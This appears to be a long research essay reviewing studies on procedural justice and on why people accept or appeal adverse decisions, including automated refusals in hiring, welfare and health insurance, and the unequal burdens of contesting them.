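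It's unclear how well the Swedish results apply to individual refusals. Esaiasson and colleagues studied policies that affect many people at once, and they warn against assuming that people react the same way to decisions about themselves. But they add that in many laboratory experiments on decisions about individuals, the outcome had a far larger effect than the procedure, and that the researchers who ran those experiments treated this only as a check that the experiment had worked.

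The comparison between winners and losers is also less relevant to appeals, because everyone with an adverse decision has lost. The outcome can't explain why only one of two people with the same refusal appeals, although one may have more at stake. Procedure might explain some of the difference. A review of 45 studies, cited by MacCoun, found that fair procedures typically matter more to people with bad outcomes than to those with good ones. Esaiasson and colleagues found no such pattern in their experiments, so fair procedures may have the same modest effect on losers as on everyone else.

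### Winning acceptance after the decision

Most of this research concerns what happens before a decision. But someone who receives an automated refusal often has no contact with the organisation until the letter arrives, so what the organisation does afterwards may matter more. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022), in *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, identify four things an authority can do after a decision: choose how to announce it, explain it publicly, let people comment or take part, and reduce the harm it causes.

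*Det är inte över förrän det är över* (2023), a Swedish summary of the research, describes two survey experiments about a fictional school closure in Sweden. 2,911 participants imagined the closure as members of the public, and 3,704 imagined that their own child attended the school. The researchers varied how the authority announced and explained the closure, whether it had consulted people beforehand, and whether the people affected could influence how the closure was carried out, for example by discussing school transport.

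The imagined parents were harder to win over, but the second experiment clearly supported the idea that authorities can increase acceptance after a decision. Telling parents directly, explaining the closure in terms of benefits such as better teaching, and giving them a say in carrying it out each helped, whether or not the authority had consulted parents beforehand. The researchers caution that reading about a closure differs from living through one.

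Parents in this experiment could change the bus timetable but not save the school, so their say was not an appeal. A benefits agency could similarly invite comments on a cut in home care and offer to discuss which days the carer will come. That might be considerate, but it might also make people less likely to appeal a cut that was wrong.

### Can fair treatment keep wronged people quiet?

Some critics of procedural justice research worry that authorities will use it in this way. MacCoun describes a judge who was trying to settle an injury case. The lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer thought she might refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, led her into an empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between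 customers and claims adjusters more formal, in the hope that fewer customers would contest their claims.

Symbols of judicial authority, such as robes and temple-like courthouses, may help people accept a court decision that goes against them. *Losing but Accepting* reports a survey experiment in which seeing such symbols changed how strongly people's belief in the Supreme Court's legitimacy led them to accept a ruling they disliked, even though the symbols gave them no new information about whether the ruling was right.

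The critics often call the danger "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's failure to see how institutions work against them. The psychologist Ronald Cohen argued in 1985 that employers could gain workers' loyalty by offering them a limited say, while the two sides' interests remained opposed. Craig Haney wrote in 1991 that America's preoccupation with due process distracts it from large social inequalities. In 1993 Dennis Fox extended the criticism to researchers, arguing that they dismissed unjust outcomes too easily and assumed it was good for people to see the law as legitimate.

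Defenders of the research reply that its leading figures raised the problem themselves. Lind, Kanfer and Earley warned that voice could make a patently unfair procedure seem fair, especially if the decision-maker hid that comments would change nothing. Tyler has also argued that the research describes when people defer to authorities, without claiming that they should. These replies defend the researchers' motives but don't reduce the danger.

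People may value being heard, in which case a respectful hearing gives them something they want. It also seems condescending for academics to tell people that they are wrong to be satisfied. But it is hard to tell what people want. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choosing a procedure in advance preferred the one most likely to get them a good outcome, while people who already knew the outcome judged the procedure by how they had been treated. The difference might reflect what people learned from experience, or it might help them accept a loss.

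There's also evidence that fair treatment has limited power to pacify people. It had less effect on the union members who felt little connection to American society, although the critics might have expected a disadvantaged minority to be the easiest to placate. Esaiasson and colleagues cite MacCoun's warning about manipulation as an example of the view they dispute. If changing the procedure barely changes acceptance, authorities can't use fair procedures to talk many people out of their grievances.

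That is reassuring about public opinion but less so about appeals, because so few people appeal. Suppose Medicare Advantage insurers began sending friendlier letters, and one in five of the patients and doctors who would have appealed accepted the denial instead. The letters would have changed the response to only 2.3% of denials, a small effect of the kind Esaiasson and colleagues might predict. But insurers would receive about 94,000 fewer appeals a year. If the overturn rate stayed at 80.7%, about 76,000 denials that insurers would have at least partly reversed would stand.

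MacCoun suggests treating the dispute as a factual question. Researchers can compare what people believe about a procedure and its outcomes with what happens, without deciding for them what is just. For an overseer, the important comparison is between how fair people think a procedure is and how often it produces the right answer.

### When does acceptance suggest that a decision was right?

Acceptance is evidence that a decision was correct only if people accept correct decisions more often than wrong ones. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applications and 200 of the refusals are wrong. The table shows what an overseer would find among the people who accept their refusals.

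| Share who accept a correct refusal | Share who accept a wrong refusal | Refusals accepted | Wrong refusals among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 720 | 80 (11%) |
| 80% | 80% | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| 90% | 90% | 900 | 180 (20%) |

In the first row, people can partly tell when the agency has made a mistake, so accepted refusals are wrong about half as often as refusals in general. In the other two rows they can't tell, so accepted refusals are wrong just as often as refusals in general. If an agency moved from the first row to the third by improving its letters, complaints would fall sharply, but people would accept more than twice as many wrong refusals.

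People do sometimes notice mistakes despite a fair process. In a study by Skitka and Houston, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair however well the trial had gone. The quality of the trial influenced people's judgments only when the case was ambiguous. Experiments by Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos suggest that this is because people use the fairness of a procedure as a substitute for information about the outcome. Voice affected people less if they knew what others had received. Someone who can't see the data behind a refusal has little besides the procedure to judge it by.

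People's sense of fairness can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the experiments by Hildreth and colleagues, participants on average rated the procedure well above the middle of the scale, and one of the questions behind that rating asked whether the evaluation of their work would be fair. Nobody evaluated the work, and the experimenters picked the winners at random. The participants had no way of knowing this, just as a claimant has no way of knowing that a reviewer never opened the file.

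Thibaut and Walker found a similar problem in a procedure that worked as intended. Their participants thought the adversarial method was the fairest, but it produced a more slanted set of facts than an investigation by a neutral third party. Thibaut and Walker concluded that the adversarial method suits disputes over competing interests and that an investigation is better for establishing the truth. Many disputes about automated decisions are at least partly about facts, such as whether an adult son still lives at home.

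A procedure can both seem fairer and be more accurate if the people it affects know something the decision-maker doesn't. If the agency asked the woman on home care who lived with her before it calculated her hours, she would feel heard and the agency would learn that the register was out of date. If it asked for her comments only after making a final decision, she might still feel heard, but she would get the eighteen hours calculated from the outdated register.

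## Do people respond to an algorithm's refusal as they do to an official's?

People seem to want many of the same things from software as from human authorities: reasons, a chance to object, and a person who can change the result. But they are more likely to call a refusal unfair when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from an official, and they say they would be at least as likely to challenge it. Nearly all of the evidence comes from hypothetical decisions, so it is less reliable about what people do than about what they want.

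### What makes an automated refusal seem fair

Some people object to statistical judgements about individuals however the software explains them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in Britain about fictional cases, including refusals of loans, promotions and cheap car insurance, and then ran online studies with 325 and 65 people. Some interviewees found the software impersonal or complained that it left no room to negotiate. One doubted that it made sense to ask whether a computer that simply follows instructions is fair. Interviewees were more willing to endorse a refusal if they could see what the applicant might have done differently, such as asking for a smaller loan. In the online studies, the style of explanation mattered mainly when people could compare several styles.

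Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested three safeguards at once. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected with the help of an algorithm. They randomly varied four details:

- whether the bank explained how each factor had counted and what would have changed the result
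- whether a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence
- whether Kim could contest the decision
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

Explanations made the information Kim received seem much fairer, accounting for 22% of the variation in ratings that remained after allowing for the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.22). The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer (partial eta squared = 0.14). Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if it made no difference as if it made one.

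Letting Kim contest the decision increased people's belief that the bank could correct a mistake more than their belief that Kim had a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a say was −1.84 when Kim could not contest the decision. It rose to −0.81 or −0.65 when Kim could, depending on the kind of review. The ratings may have stayed negative because Kim could object only after the bank had said no.

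Some participants did care about human involvement, despite the result for oversight. In their written comments, 75 of the 267 asked for more of it, whether or not the scenario already included an employee, and 13 wanted a person to make every final decision. They may have wanted more than an employee who looks only at doubtful cases.

### What job seekers would choose

A newer experiment found that human involvement matters a great deal if the human makes the decision. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) recruited 1,919 American job seekers, about three-quarters of whom said an AI system had evaluated them before. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options that differ in several ways at once, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

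Each job seeker made eight choices between two hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied six features of each system: who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after a rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that job seekers would choose a system, averaged over the other features.

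| Change to the hiring system | Increase in probability of choice |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | 0.272 |
| Applicants can get a human review after a rejection | 0.156 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 0.129 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 0.068 |

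People chose systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time and systems without one 42.3% of the time. Putting a human in charge affected their choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points, and the difference between the two effects could not be distinguished from zero.

Wang and colleagues suggest that human involvement mattered more here than in the loan experiment because they asked about who decides, while the bank employee only supervised. They also had people choose between systems instead of rating the fairness of one.

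The 0.272 combines two arrangements. In one, the AI makes suggestions and a human decides on every applicant. In the other, the AI screens applicants first and a human chooses among those who pass, so the human never sees the people the AI rejects and can't correct a wrongful rejection at that stage. Yet job seekers liked the second arrangement almost as much as the first (0.257 against 0.287), and the gap did not grow when wrongful rejections were more common. An employer could therefore gain most of the approval that comes with a human decision-maker without having anyone check the AI's refusals.

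### Is an appeal worth more when there are more errors?

People might value an appeal because it can reverse a mistake, or because it shows that the employer takes them seriously. Thibaut and Walker's theory of control emphasised the first benefit, and Lind and Tyler's theory of respect emphasised the second. If reversing mistakes is all that matters, an appeal should become more valuable as mistakes become more common.

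When the hiring system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, offering an appeal raised the probability that people would choose the system by 0.150. At an error rate of 30%, this effect was larger by an estimated 0.001. It would have tripled to 0.450 if people valued an appeal in proportion to the number of mistakes it could reverse.

A study can fail to find a difference because it is too small or its measurements are too noisy. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. They then ran two one-sided tests, one against a fall of at least 0.05 and one against a rise of at least 0.05. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval entirely between −0.05 and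 0.05. The interval for the appeal ran from −0.020 to 0.022, well within that range, so it passed both tests.

The bias audit and the option of a human evaluation from the start also passed, but putting a human in charge did not. Its value fell by 0.046 between the lowest and highest error rates, though one would expect it to rise if people wanted a human mainly to catch mistakes. The fall was not significant in a different statistical model, so it may not be real.

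A rough calculation also suggests that people wanted more from an appeal than corrections. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections changed the probability of choice by about 0.014. Offering an appeal raised that probability by 0.150, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by 10.5 points. But with an error rate of 10%, an appeal that fixed every mistake could remove only 10 points. The calculation assumes that the pattern continues below 10%, which the experiment didn't test, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating the effects as exact exchange rates.

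These results don't show that appeals fail to correct errors, or that applicants don't care whether they do. The descriptions said only that a human review was available, not how often it succeeded or how much effort it took. The researchers note that people may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated. Either belief could keep a desire for corrections from showing in the results. People may also have counted the attractive features of each system without considering how an appeal and an error rate interact.

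Many people might also prefer a system that allows appeals but never appeal a rejection themselves. And if job seekers want an appeal just as much from an accurate system as from an inaccurate one, an employer can't judge how accurate the system is from the demand for appeals.

An employer also cannot infer from a steady flow of applications that people accept the system. In the same study, 7.8% of respondents doubted that employers had the right to use AI in this way but still intended to apply to employers that did.

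### People who depend on benefits

Unlike many job seekers, people who need benefits usually can't go elsewhere. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how many extra wrongful refusals they would accept in return for faster decisions.

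The first of their three studies used a representative sample of 987 Americans, a fifth of whom received welfare benefits. Participants considered 36 scenarios in which an AI program was one to six weeks faster than a public servant but wrongly refused 5% to 30% more claims. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, people who answered for themselves would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. Benefit claimants rated the AI 5.9 points lower than other people did.

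The second study had 1,462 participants in the UK, almost half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Claimants again rated the AI lower than non-claimants did, by 5.7 points. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, the average rating across both groups was 45.4, slightly in favour of the human.

In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Faster decisions are the main selling point of these systems, but claimants, who would receive them, gave speed only about half as much weight as other people did. They also gave accuracy about 9% less weight, even though they are the ones who would lose money from mistakes.

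People who don't claim benefits also overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI, by 6.4 points in the American sample and 4.2 points in the British one, even though the British participants could earn a small bonus for accurate guesses. There was no credible evidence that people guessed better if they had claimed other benefits or knew someone on benefits. An official who would be content with an automated decision therefore shouldn't assume that claimants who don't object feel the same way.

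The British study also tested whether the promise of an appeal would make the AI more acceptable. The researchers told some participants that claimants unhappy with the AI's decision could appeal to a public servant. Those participants were more likely to believe that an appeal was possible, but their preferences hardly changed (standardised effect 0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07). Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the research, describes the promise as slightly increasing trust in AI, but the paper reports no statistically significant effect on preferences.

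This looks inconsistent with the loan and hiring experiments, in which an appeal clearly helped. The difference may come from what people were comparing. The job seekers saw systems with and without an appeal side by side, and some of the people who read about Kim were told that no appeal was possible. Each British participant saw only one version and chose between an AI and a public servant. They may have assumed that claimants could appeal the public servant's decision too. An appeal can make one algorithm more attractive than another without making either as attractive as a person.

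### Do people challenge algorithms less?

There are good reasons to expect people to respond differently to an algorithm's refusal. It may be unclear who is responsible for a program's mistake, and a claimant can't easily argue with a calculation that nobody can explain. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this for the research organisation RAND in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, using a representative sample of 5,000 Americans.

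Everyone read two stories. In the first, an employer turned down a well-qualified job seeker after assessing a CV and a video interview. In the second, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible person's claim for unemployment benefit as possible fraud and denied it. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned people to a version in which either an algorithm or humans made the assessment.

People judged the same refusal much less fair when it came from an algorithm. In the job story, 65.3% thought the algorithm's process was unfair, compared with 23.4% for the human process. In the benefit story, the figures were 70% and 41.5%. Even when the story made clear that the applicant was eligible, most people did not call the human process unfair. Some of the gap in the second story arose because people who had read about one algorithm were harsher on the next. But among those who had read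 about humans first, 65.4% still called the algorithm's process unfair.

The researchers then asked people to imagine that the decision was about them and to say how likely they would be to respond in various ways. The table covers only those who had called the process unfair. The rows add up to more than 100% because people could consider more than one response likely.

| Story and decision-maker | Would do nothing | Would complain or appeal | Would sue | Would join a class action |
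|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, algorithm | 56.5% | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% |
| Job, human | 56.7% | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Benefit, algorithm | 23.8% | 87.2% | 43.4% | 61.1% |
| Benefit, human | 32.6% | 79.8% | 41.0% | 55.8% |

In the job story, the only statistically significant difference was that people were more willing to join a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of a group) against the algorithm than against a human. In the benefit story, they were also more likely to complain or appeal, and less likely to do nothing, when the algorithm decided. The type of decision mattered far more than who made it. Even when a human decided, people were much more willing to contest a clearly mistaken denial of benefits than a disappointing decision on a job application.

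These comparisons understate the difference, because far more people called the algorithm unfair. The few who objected to the human recruiters may also have been unusually ready to complain. Comparing everyone who read each version avoids both problems. In the job story, about 32% of those who read about the algorithm thought it unfair and said they would probably complain or appeal, against 11% of those who read about humans. In the benefit story, the figures were 61% and 33%. By this measure, an algorithm's refusal would attract roughly two to three times as many complaints from people who felt wronged.

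In Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's terms, the algorithm mainly affected naming, which is whether people saw themselves as having been harmed. It had much less effect on whether people who felt wronged would go on to make a claim.

The survey also provides a little evidence against the idea that people give up because they don't know whom to blame. Among those who thought the benefit decision was unfair but would probably do nothing, 14.7% gave this reason when an algorithm had decided and 27.3% when humans had. But these groups were small, the difference was not statistically significant, and Treyger and colleagues have little confidence in this part of the data.

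The more serious limitation is that these experiments measured intentions, and none of them followed people who had received a real refusal to count how many appealed. More than 80% of the people who objected to the algorithm's benefit decision said they would probably complain or appeal, while patients and doctors appeal only 11.5% of refusals in Medicare Advantage. The two settings are very different, but ticking a box is clearly easier than filing an appeal. The comparison between algorithms and humans still holds if people overestimate their willingness to appeal by the same amount in both cases. It would fail if automated refusals were harder to contest in practice, for example because the letter gave no reasons or didn't name anyone to call.

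Readers of the stories also knew that an algorithm had made the decision and that the applicant was qualified or eligible, which people often don't know about their own cases. In the hypothetical home-care case, the woman's letter might say only that the agency had reassessed her needs, so she wouldn't know there was any software to be suspicious of.

### Discrimination may provoke less anger than error

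People seem to suspect algorithms of making mistakes more than of being prejudiced. In the RAND survey's general comparison, 66.3% of those with an opinion thought humans made more accurate decisions, and 18.1% thought algorithms did. But 58.5% thought algorithms were less biased, and 22.9% thought humans were.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, found that people were less outraged by gender discrimination in hiring when an algorithm caused it than when a person did. The researchers' explanation is that people don't think a machine has prejudiced motives. The pattern held even among Norwegian technology workers who said they knew a lot about AI. In another experiment, people were angrier at the algorithm's discrimination if its programmers were men at a company with a reputation for sexism. This fits the explanation,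 because people then had a human motive to blame.

People were also less likely to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm discriminated, which Bigman and colleagues suggest could weaken collective action against systemic discrimination. The RAND respondents, by contrast, were more willing to join a class action against an algorithm. But the stories they read contained no sign of discrimination, and they were imagining a loss of their own. Someone might readily fight a program that got their record wrong, yet blame no one when it disadvantages women as a group.

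Researchers haven't settled whether people excuse algorithms in this way. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report four studies, with 1,252 participants in total, in which people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. In all of this research, though, participants knew that discrimination had occurred. A woman rejected by an employer's software usually sees only her own rejection, which can't show her that the software treats men better.

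## Why do people stay silent about decisions they think are wrong?

Many people think a decision about them was wrong but don't challenge it. If they hold back because a challenge seems futile or too burdensome, their silence is resigned acceptance. A woman who can't see that an employer's software favours men is in a different position, because she has no reason to complain about it.

About half of the privately insured Americans who told the Commonwealth Fund about a refusal had not appealed. AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026) gives the reasons of those who did not appeal a refusal of prior authorisation: 43% doubted that an appeal would make a difference, 34% weren't sure they had the right to appeal, and 32% didn't know whom to contact. Some people gave more than one reason, but more than half did not mention even the most common one, doubt that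 an appeal would help.

Oscar, a man in his thirties in a Commonwealth Fund focus group, shows how the reasons can combine. His insurer refused to pay for laboratory tests. He was busy, he was afraid of damaging his credit record, and he admitted he didn't know much about how credit worked. He paid the bill, although he didn't want to. In the insurer's records, he would look the same as a customer who agreed with the refusal.

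### A mistaken belief that nothing corrects

Suppose an insurer refuses a claim worth $1,000, and an appeal would take $300 worth of the patient's time whether or not she wins. If her chance of winning is *p*, her expected gain from appealing is *p* × $1,000 − $300.

Suppose her true chance of winning is 80%, so an appeal would gain her $500 on average. If she believes the chance is only 20%, she expects to lose $100 and stays silent. An appeal would seem worthwhile only if she believed her chance was above 30%. Her pessimism therefore costs her $500 on average, and she never finds out that she was wrong, because only an appeal would have shown her.

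Excessive optimism tends to correct itself. A patient who thinks her chance of winning an appeal is 80% when it is really 20% will appeal, probably lose, and expect less next time. People who are too pessimistic to appeal don't get this correction, so their pessimism should last longer, even if people start out too optimistic just as often.

A single success might change a pessimist's mind, but it is difficult to get a pessimist to appeal the first time. Suppose the patient based her 20% estimate on five friends who appealed, one of whom won. If she appealed and won too, she would know of two wins in six attempts, or 33%, and would appeal the next time.

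Some people don't appeal because they expect no response, and they may be right. West's survey of social media users, *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (2018), included 245 people who chose not to appeal. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) report in *Designing for Contestation* that some of them said they did not know how, while others did not expect a response. Some of the users who did appeal never got an answer. Better information about appeals would not help people who expect no response unless the platform also started answering.

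Resignation can reduce the number of adverse decisions. Mary, a woman in her twenties, took part in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups. Her insurer had also refused a claim for laboratory tests. She still had the health problem but didn't want to go back to the doctor, because she thought the insurer would very likely refuse to pay again. If she never seeks care, she has no refusal to appeal, so the insurer would record fewer denials without much change in its appeal rate.

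### What contesting costs people

The $300 in the example stands for burdens that are often hard to express in dollars. Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied these burdens among people seeking land near Chennai, India, and housing assistance around Boston. They interviewed 44 people, according to Harvard CRCS's project summary, *Contestability on the Margins*. The interviewees included applicants, officials, lawyers and charity workers. Human officials made the decisions in both places, so the study is about the difficulty of challenging public agencies in general.

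The Indian applicants were Irula, members of an Indigenous community with high rates of poverty and landlessness. They were seeking a *patta*, a free land deed that a family needs before it can build a house. To apply or follow up, they had to take time off work, travel long distances to government offices and pay for copies of their documents. Officials often demanded bribes to acknowledge an application, or said they had never received it. Several women were reluctant to meet officials alone because, unlike educated people, they could not "speak well or courageously".

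They also had reason to fear retaliation. Residents of one village said that an elected local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him. Even so, the Irula applicants were generally willing to contest decisions, especially as a group. Officials had repeatedly refused one woman a widow's welfare card because her husband had disappeared and she had no death certificate. She and others in similar circumstances went together to demand the cards, attracted media attention and got them immediately.

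In Boston, applicants had a formal right to appeal and less reason to fear officials, but some still didn't want to appeal. When the housing authority refused to give priority to a woman who had come from El Salvador, she didn't want to "stir up trouble" because she was grateful that the United States had let her stay. Her case manager persuaded her to appeal, and she won. She still didn't understand why the authority had refused her, and she insisted that she wouldn't appeal again.

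Her case differs from the example of the pessimistic patient because learning that an appeal could succeed did not change what she planned to do next. The hardest part of appealing, for her, seems to have been the feeling that she was bothering people who had been kind to her. Publishing a high overturn rate would not ease that feeling.

### Too exhausted to ask

Forms and legal language don't seem to be the main obstacle to contesting a decision. English homelessness law makes it easy to ask for a review, but this doesn't appear to lead far more people to do so. Someone who disagrees with a council's decision has 21 days to request an internal review. They don't have to know any law, and a more senior official who didn't make the original decision considers the case afresh.

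Cowan, Dymond and colleagues surveyed councils about these reviews five times between 1998 and 2014 (*Reconsidering Mandatory Reconsideration*, 2017). In the last survey, 61% of the councils that answered the question had received five or fewer requests in six months. Councils rejected 57,520 applications for housing assistance that year. The researchers concluded that only a tiny proportion of aggrieved applicants asked for a review. They couldn't calculate an exact rate because the government didn't collect figures on reviews and fewer than half of the councils responded.

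In *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), some of the same researchers had examined why most welfare applicants don't challenge adverse decisions even though they still need help. They spent about a year in each of two places, observing how officials worked and then interviewing people whose applications had failed or who were unhappy with the housing they received. One explanation they found was "applicant fatigue".

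Ng (2020), in *Public and Private Realms of the Administrative Justice System*, attributes this fatigue to other events in people's lives, often the same events that made them homeless, which leave them with too little energy for an appeal. Ng adds that some people may let go of a bad decision as something that happened during a difficult period. Neither response means they think the decision was right.

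People can also run out of energy after they start contesting a decision. Legal needs surveys ask people about problems the law might help with, whether or not they speak to a lawyer. Cowan and colleagues cite a finding by the legal scholar Hazel Genn that about half the people who try to handle such a problem by themselves give up. A count of completed appeals would leave out these people along with those who never tried.

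People have more chances to give up when an appeal has more stages. Since reforms in 2012, people in Britain who disagree with a benefit decision have had to ask the department that made it to reconsider before they can appeal to a tribunal. Cowan and colleagues think their evidence of fatigue supports the suspicion that this requirement has reduced tribunal appeals. But appeals would also fall if the department corrected more of its mistakes at the first stage, so we can't tell from the fall alone how many people gave up.

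### How helpers make an appeal possible

Karusala and colleagues found that people often needed more than an explanation to contest a refusal. Help from case managers, lawyers and charity workers made it possible. The researchers call this help "accompaniment", a term from the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer for staying with a task until the person being helped considers it finished.

Near Chennai, a charity's coordinators made it easier to appeal by putting applications together, visiting officials repeatedly and telling families when they had to attend in person. They also asked officials to sign and date copies of an application at each follow-up meeting, so that nobody could later deny having received it.

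Other help increased the chance of winning. A Boston lawyer explained that a tenant who is about to lose housing assistance might go to the hearing, apologise for the incident and promise that it won't happen again. A lawyer would instead tell the housing authority that the tenant was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and describe the changes that would prevent another incident. The facts could be the same, but the lawyer knows which ones the hearing officer needs.

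Helpers also dealt with clients' fear and distrust. One Boston case manager spoke to clients in their own language, built trust with them, and sometimes asked a client's friend to explain what an appeal could achieve. This takes much more work than adding a paragraph about appeal rights to a letter.

Many people never find such a helper. The Indian coordinators went door to door in the villages they served. In Boston, the housing authority's letters included information about legal services, but recipients didn't necessarily use it. Local organisations also used most of their limited legal help to keep people in their homes, which left less for people whose applications had failed.

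A study of health advocates in New York, *Addressing Financial Barriers to Health Care Among People Who are Low-Income*, gives a rough idea of what they can achieve. The advocates resolved 81% of the refusals of service their clients faced between 2014 and 2017, though there were only 22. One patient couldn't get the prosthetic she needed for knee surgery until an advocate noticed that the medical provider had used the wrong billing code. "Resolved" did not always mean that the insurer reversed its decision. When one boy's family lost an appeal over dental braces, an advocate found a charity to pay for them.

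The housing interviews may also make help look more decisive than it usually is. Karusala and colleagues recruited most of their applicants through charities, lawyers and case managers, so they probably met few people who had stayed silent and had no one to help them. The study shows clearly how help works, but it doesn't measure how many more people would appeal if they had it.

One part of the study did involve an algorithm. A Boston lawyer was preparing a case against software that landlords used to screen tenants. Housing charities helped find tenants the software had rejected, and the legal team helped those tenants challenge the rejections. The team could then test which applications the software accepted and how the company handled appeals, which none of the tenants could easily have done alone.

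### Do organisations cultivate resignation?

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, propose that companies help to produce resignation, so it may not be just a side effect of slow offices and tired people. They define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what digital companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage this sense of helplessness, which benefits the companies.

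The theory is about data collection. Someone who accepts a website's tracking hasn't received an adverse decision and usually has nothing to appeal. But its argument about who benefits also applies to refusals. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims worth $1,000 each. If 10% of patients appeal and 80% of them win, the insurer pays $80,000 and keeps $920,000. If half appealed and 80% of them still won, it would pay $400,000. The insurer therefore loses money by making appeals easier, unless it also saves money on handling them.

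Automation can strengthen this incentive. Horný and Hoagland (2026) point out in *Health Insurance Claim Denials* that software for reviewing claims and processing appeals has made it much cheaper for insurers to deny a claim that they later have to pay. They suggest that insurers may therefore deny more borderline claims. They also note that many denials are justified and help keep premiums down.

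Some patients suspect that insurers discourage them on purpose. John, whose insurer stopped paying for physiotherapy after his shoulder surgery, told the Commonwealth Fund's researchers that insurers seem to refuse first and "see whether or not you'll actually fight them". Insurers have an incentive to discourage challenges, but that doesn't prove they intend to. In Boston, applicants generally had ten days to answer the housing authority's letters, and people who moved often or didn't read English could easily miss the deadline. The authority set the deadline to close cases and keep scarce homes from standing empty, but it could discourage people as much as a deadline designed for that purpose.

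*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) extends the idea of resignation to AI, drawing on workshops with German school students aged 15 to 18. It defines AI resignation as the feeling that AI is inevitable and that one has little power to influence the future. One student had always wanted to be an architect but now expected AI to do the job. Others had set screen-time limits, then switched them off and blamed their own lack of self-control, although the apps may be designed to keep them watching.

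The researchers argue that such feelings help technology companies by discouraging people from resisting or demanding regulation. They include accepting opaque algorithmic decisions among the resulting everyday habits. But the workshops weren't about refusals, and the article doesn't measure whether resigned students contest fewer decisions. The students' self-blame is the finding most relevant to appeals, because self-blame can also stop a claimant from looking for a fault in the system.

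Karusala and colleagues cite more directly relevant research on vulnerable people who had been subject to AI decisions about loans, jobs and medical diagnoses. These people were more likely to express a sense of obligation or a belief in AI's authority than scepticism or a feeling of injustice. Those attitudes would also keep people quiet, but they differ from resigned acceptance because someone who trusts a decision doesn't think it is wrong.

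### Who stays silent

Evidence from American health insurance suggests that silence is spread unevenly, so the people who appeal aren't a fair cross-section of those a system refuses. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes a study in which Michal Horný, Alex Hoagland and colleagues analysed 51,299 denied claims for services to privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019.

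Patients or their healthcare providers contested about 25% of the insurance claim denials in one study, according to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025). This is far above the rate of formal appeals in the ACA marketplace, partly because "contested" here includes resubmitting a bill. Households with incomes below $50,000 were the least likely to have a denial contested. They were also the least likely to have one reversed, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Patients with lower incomes less likely to have insurance claim denials overturned* (2025). Their success rate was about 48%, compared with 52% for households earning more than $100,000.

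The pattern by race was different. Patients from historically marginalised racial and ethnic groups were generally less likely than white patients to have a denial contested, but more likely to succeed when it was. Successful challenges still saved Black and Hispanic patients less money on average than white patients. The researchers suggest that these patients may have faced more obstacles, such as understaffed doctors' offices, or that some may have contested only the most obvious mistakes.

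In the $1,000 example, an appeal that costs someone $500 instead of $300 is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 50%. A group that faces higher costs, or is more pessimistic, should therefore contest fewer denials but win a larger share of those it contests, because it leaves out the weaker cases. This fits the results by race but not by income, since poorer households contested less and also won slightly less often. They may have had weaker cases, or less help in presenting good ones.

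An insurer that learned about its mistakes only from challenges would hear least from the groups it refused most often, because those groups also contest least. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) found that insurers denied 2.11% of preventive care claims from households earning less than $30,000, and 1.02% from those earning at least $100,000. The denial rate was 1.13% for white patients, 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 2.72% for Asian patients.

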